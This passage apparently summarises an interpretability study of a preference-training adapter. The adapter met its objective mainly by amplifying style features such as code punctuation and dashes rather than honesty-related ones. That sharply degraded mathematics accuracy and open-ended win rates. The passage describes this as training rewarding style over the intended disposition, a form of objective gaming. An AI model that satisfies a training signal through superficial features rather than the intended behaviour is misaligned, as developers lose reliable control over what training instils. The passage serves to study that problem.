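The adapter relied mainly on style features. Among those it raised most in the smaller model were features for punctuation in code, dashes and the beginnings of paragraphs. Removing the style adjustments increased training error far more than removing the alignment adjustments did. This is better evidence than the fall in the alignment features' share, because shares have to add up to 100%, and the rise in style features would by itself have lowered the alignment share by about 37% in the smaller model and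 34% in the larger one.

The adapter met its training objective but badly damaged some abilities that the preference data did not cover. Ferrao and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 53% to 7% in the smaller model and from 76% to zero in the larger one. The larger model's win rate in a comparison of open-ended answers fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. Scores for general knowledge rose, and truthfulness scores changed little.

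When the researchers trained new adapters that could not adjust style features, truthfulness rose from 56.1% to 60.1% in the smaller model and from 62.1% to 62.8% in the larger one. Mathematics scores recovered to 19% in the larger model but fell to 2% in the smaller one. Preventing training from adjusting unwanted features can therefore improve the intended disposition but still affect other abilities unpredictably.

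These results may not show which features ordinary preference training strengthens. When developers trained all the weights of the 9B model on a similar objective, it kept its mathematical ability, so that training must have produced a different solution from the adapter's. The labels are also approximate, and a feature described as punctuation may also have other functions. But the experiment shows that a precise set of controls is not enough to isolate a disposition. The adapter could have raised features for honesty and left the rest unchanged, but the preference data rewarded it more for changing style.
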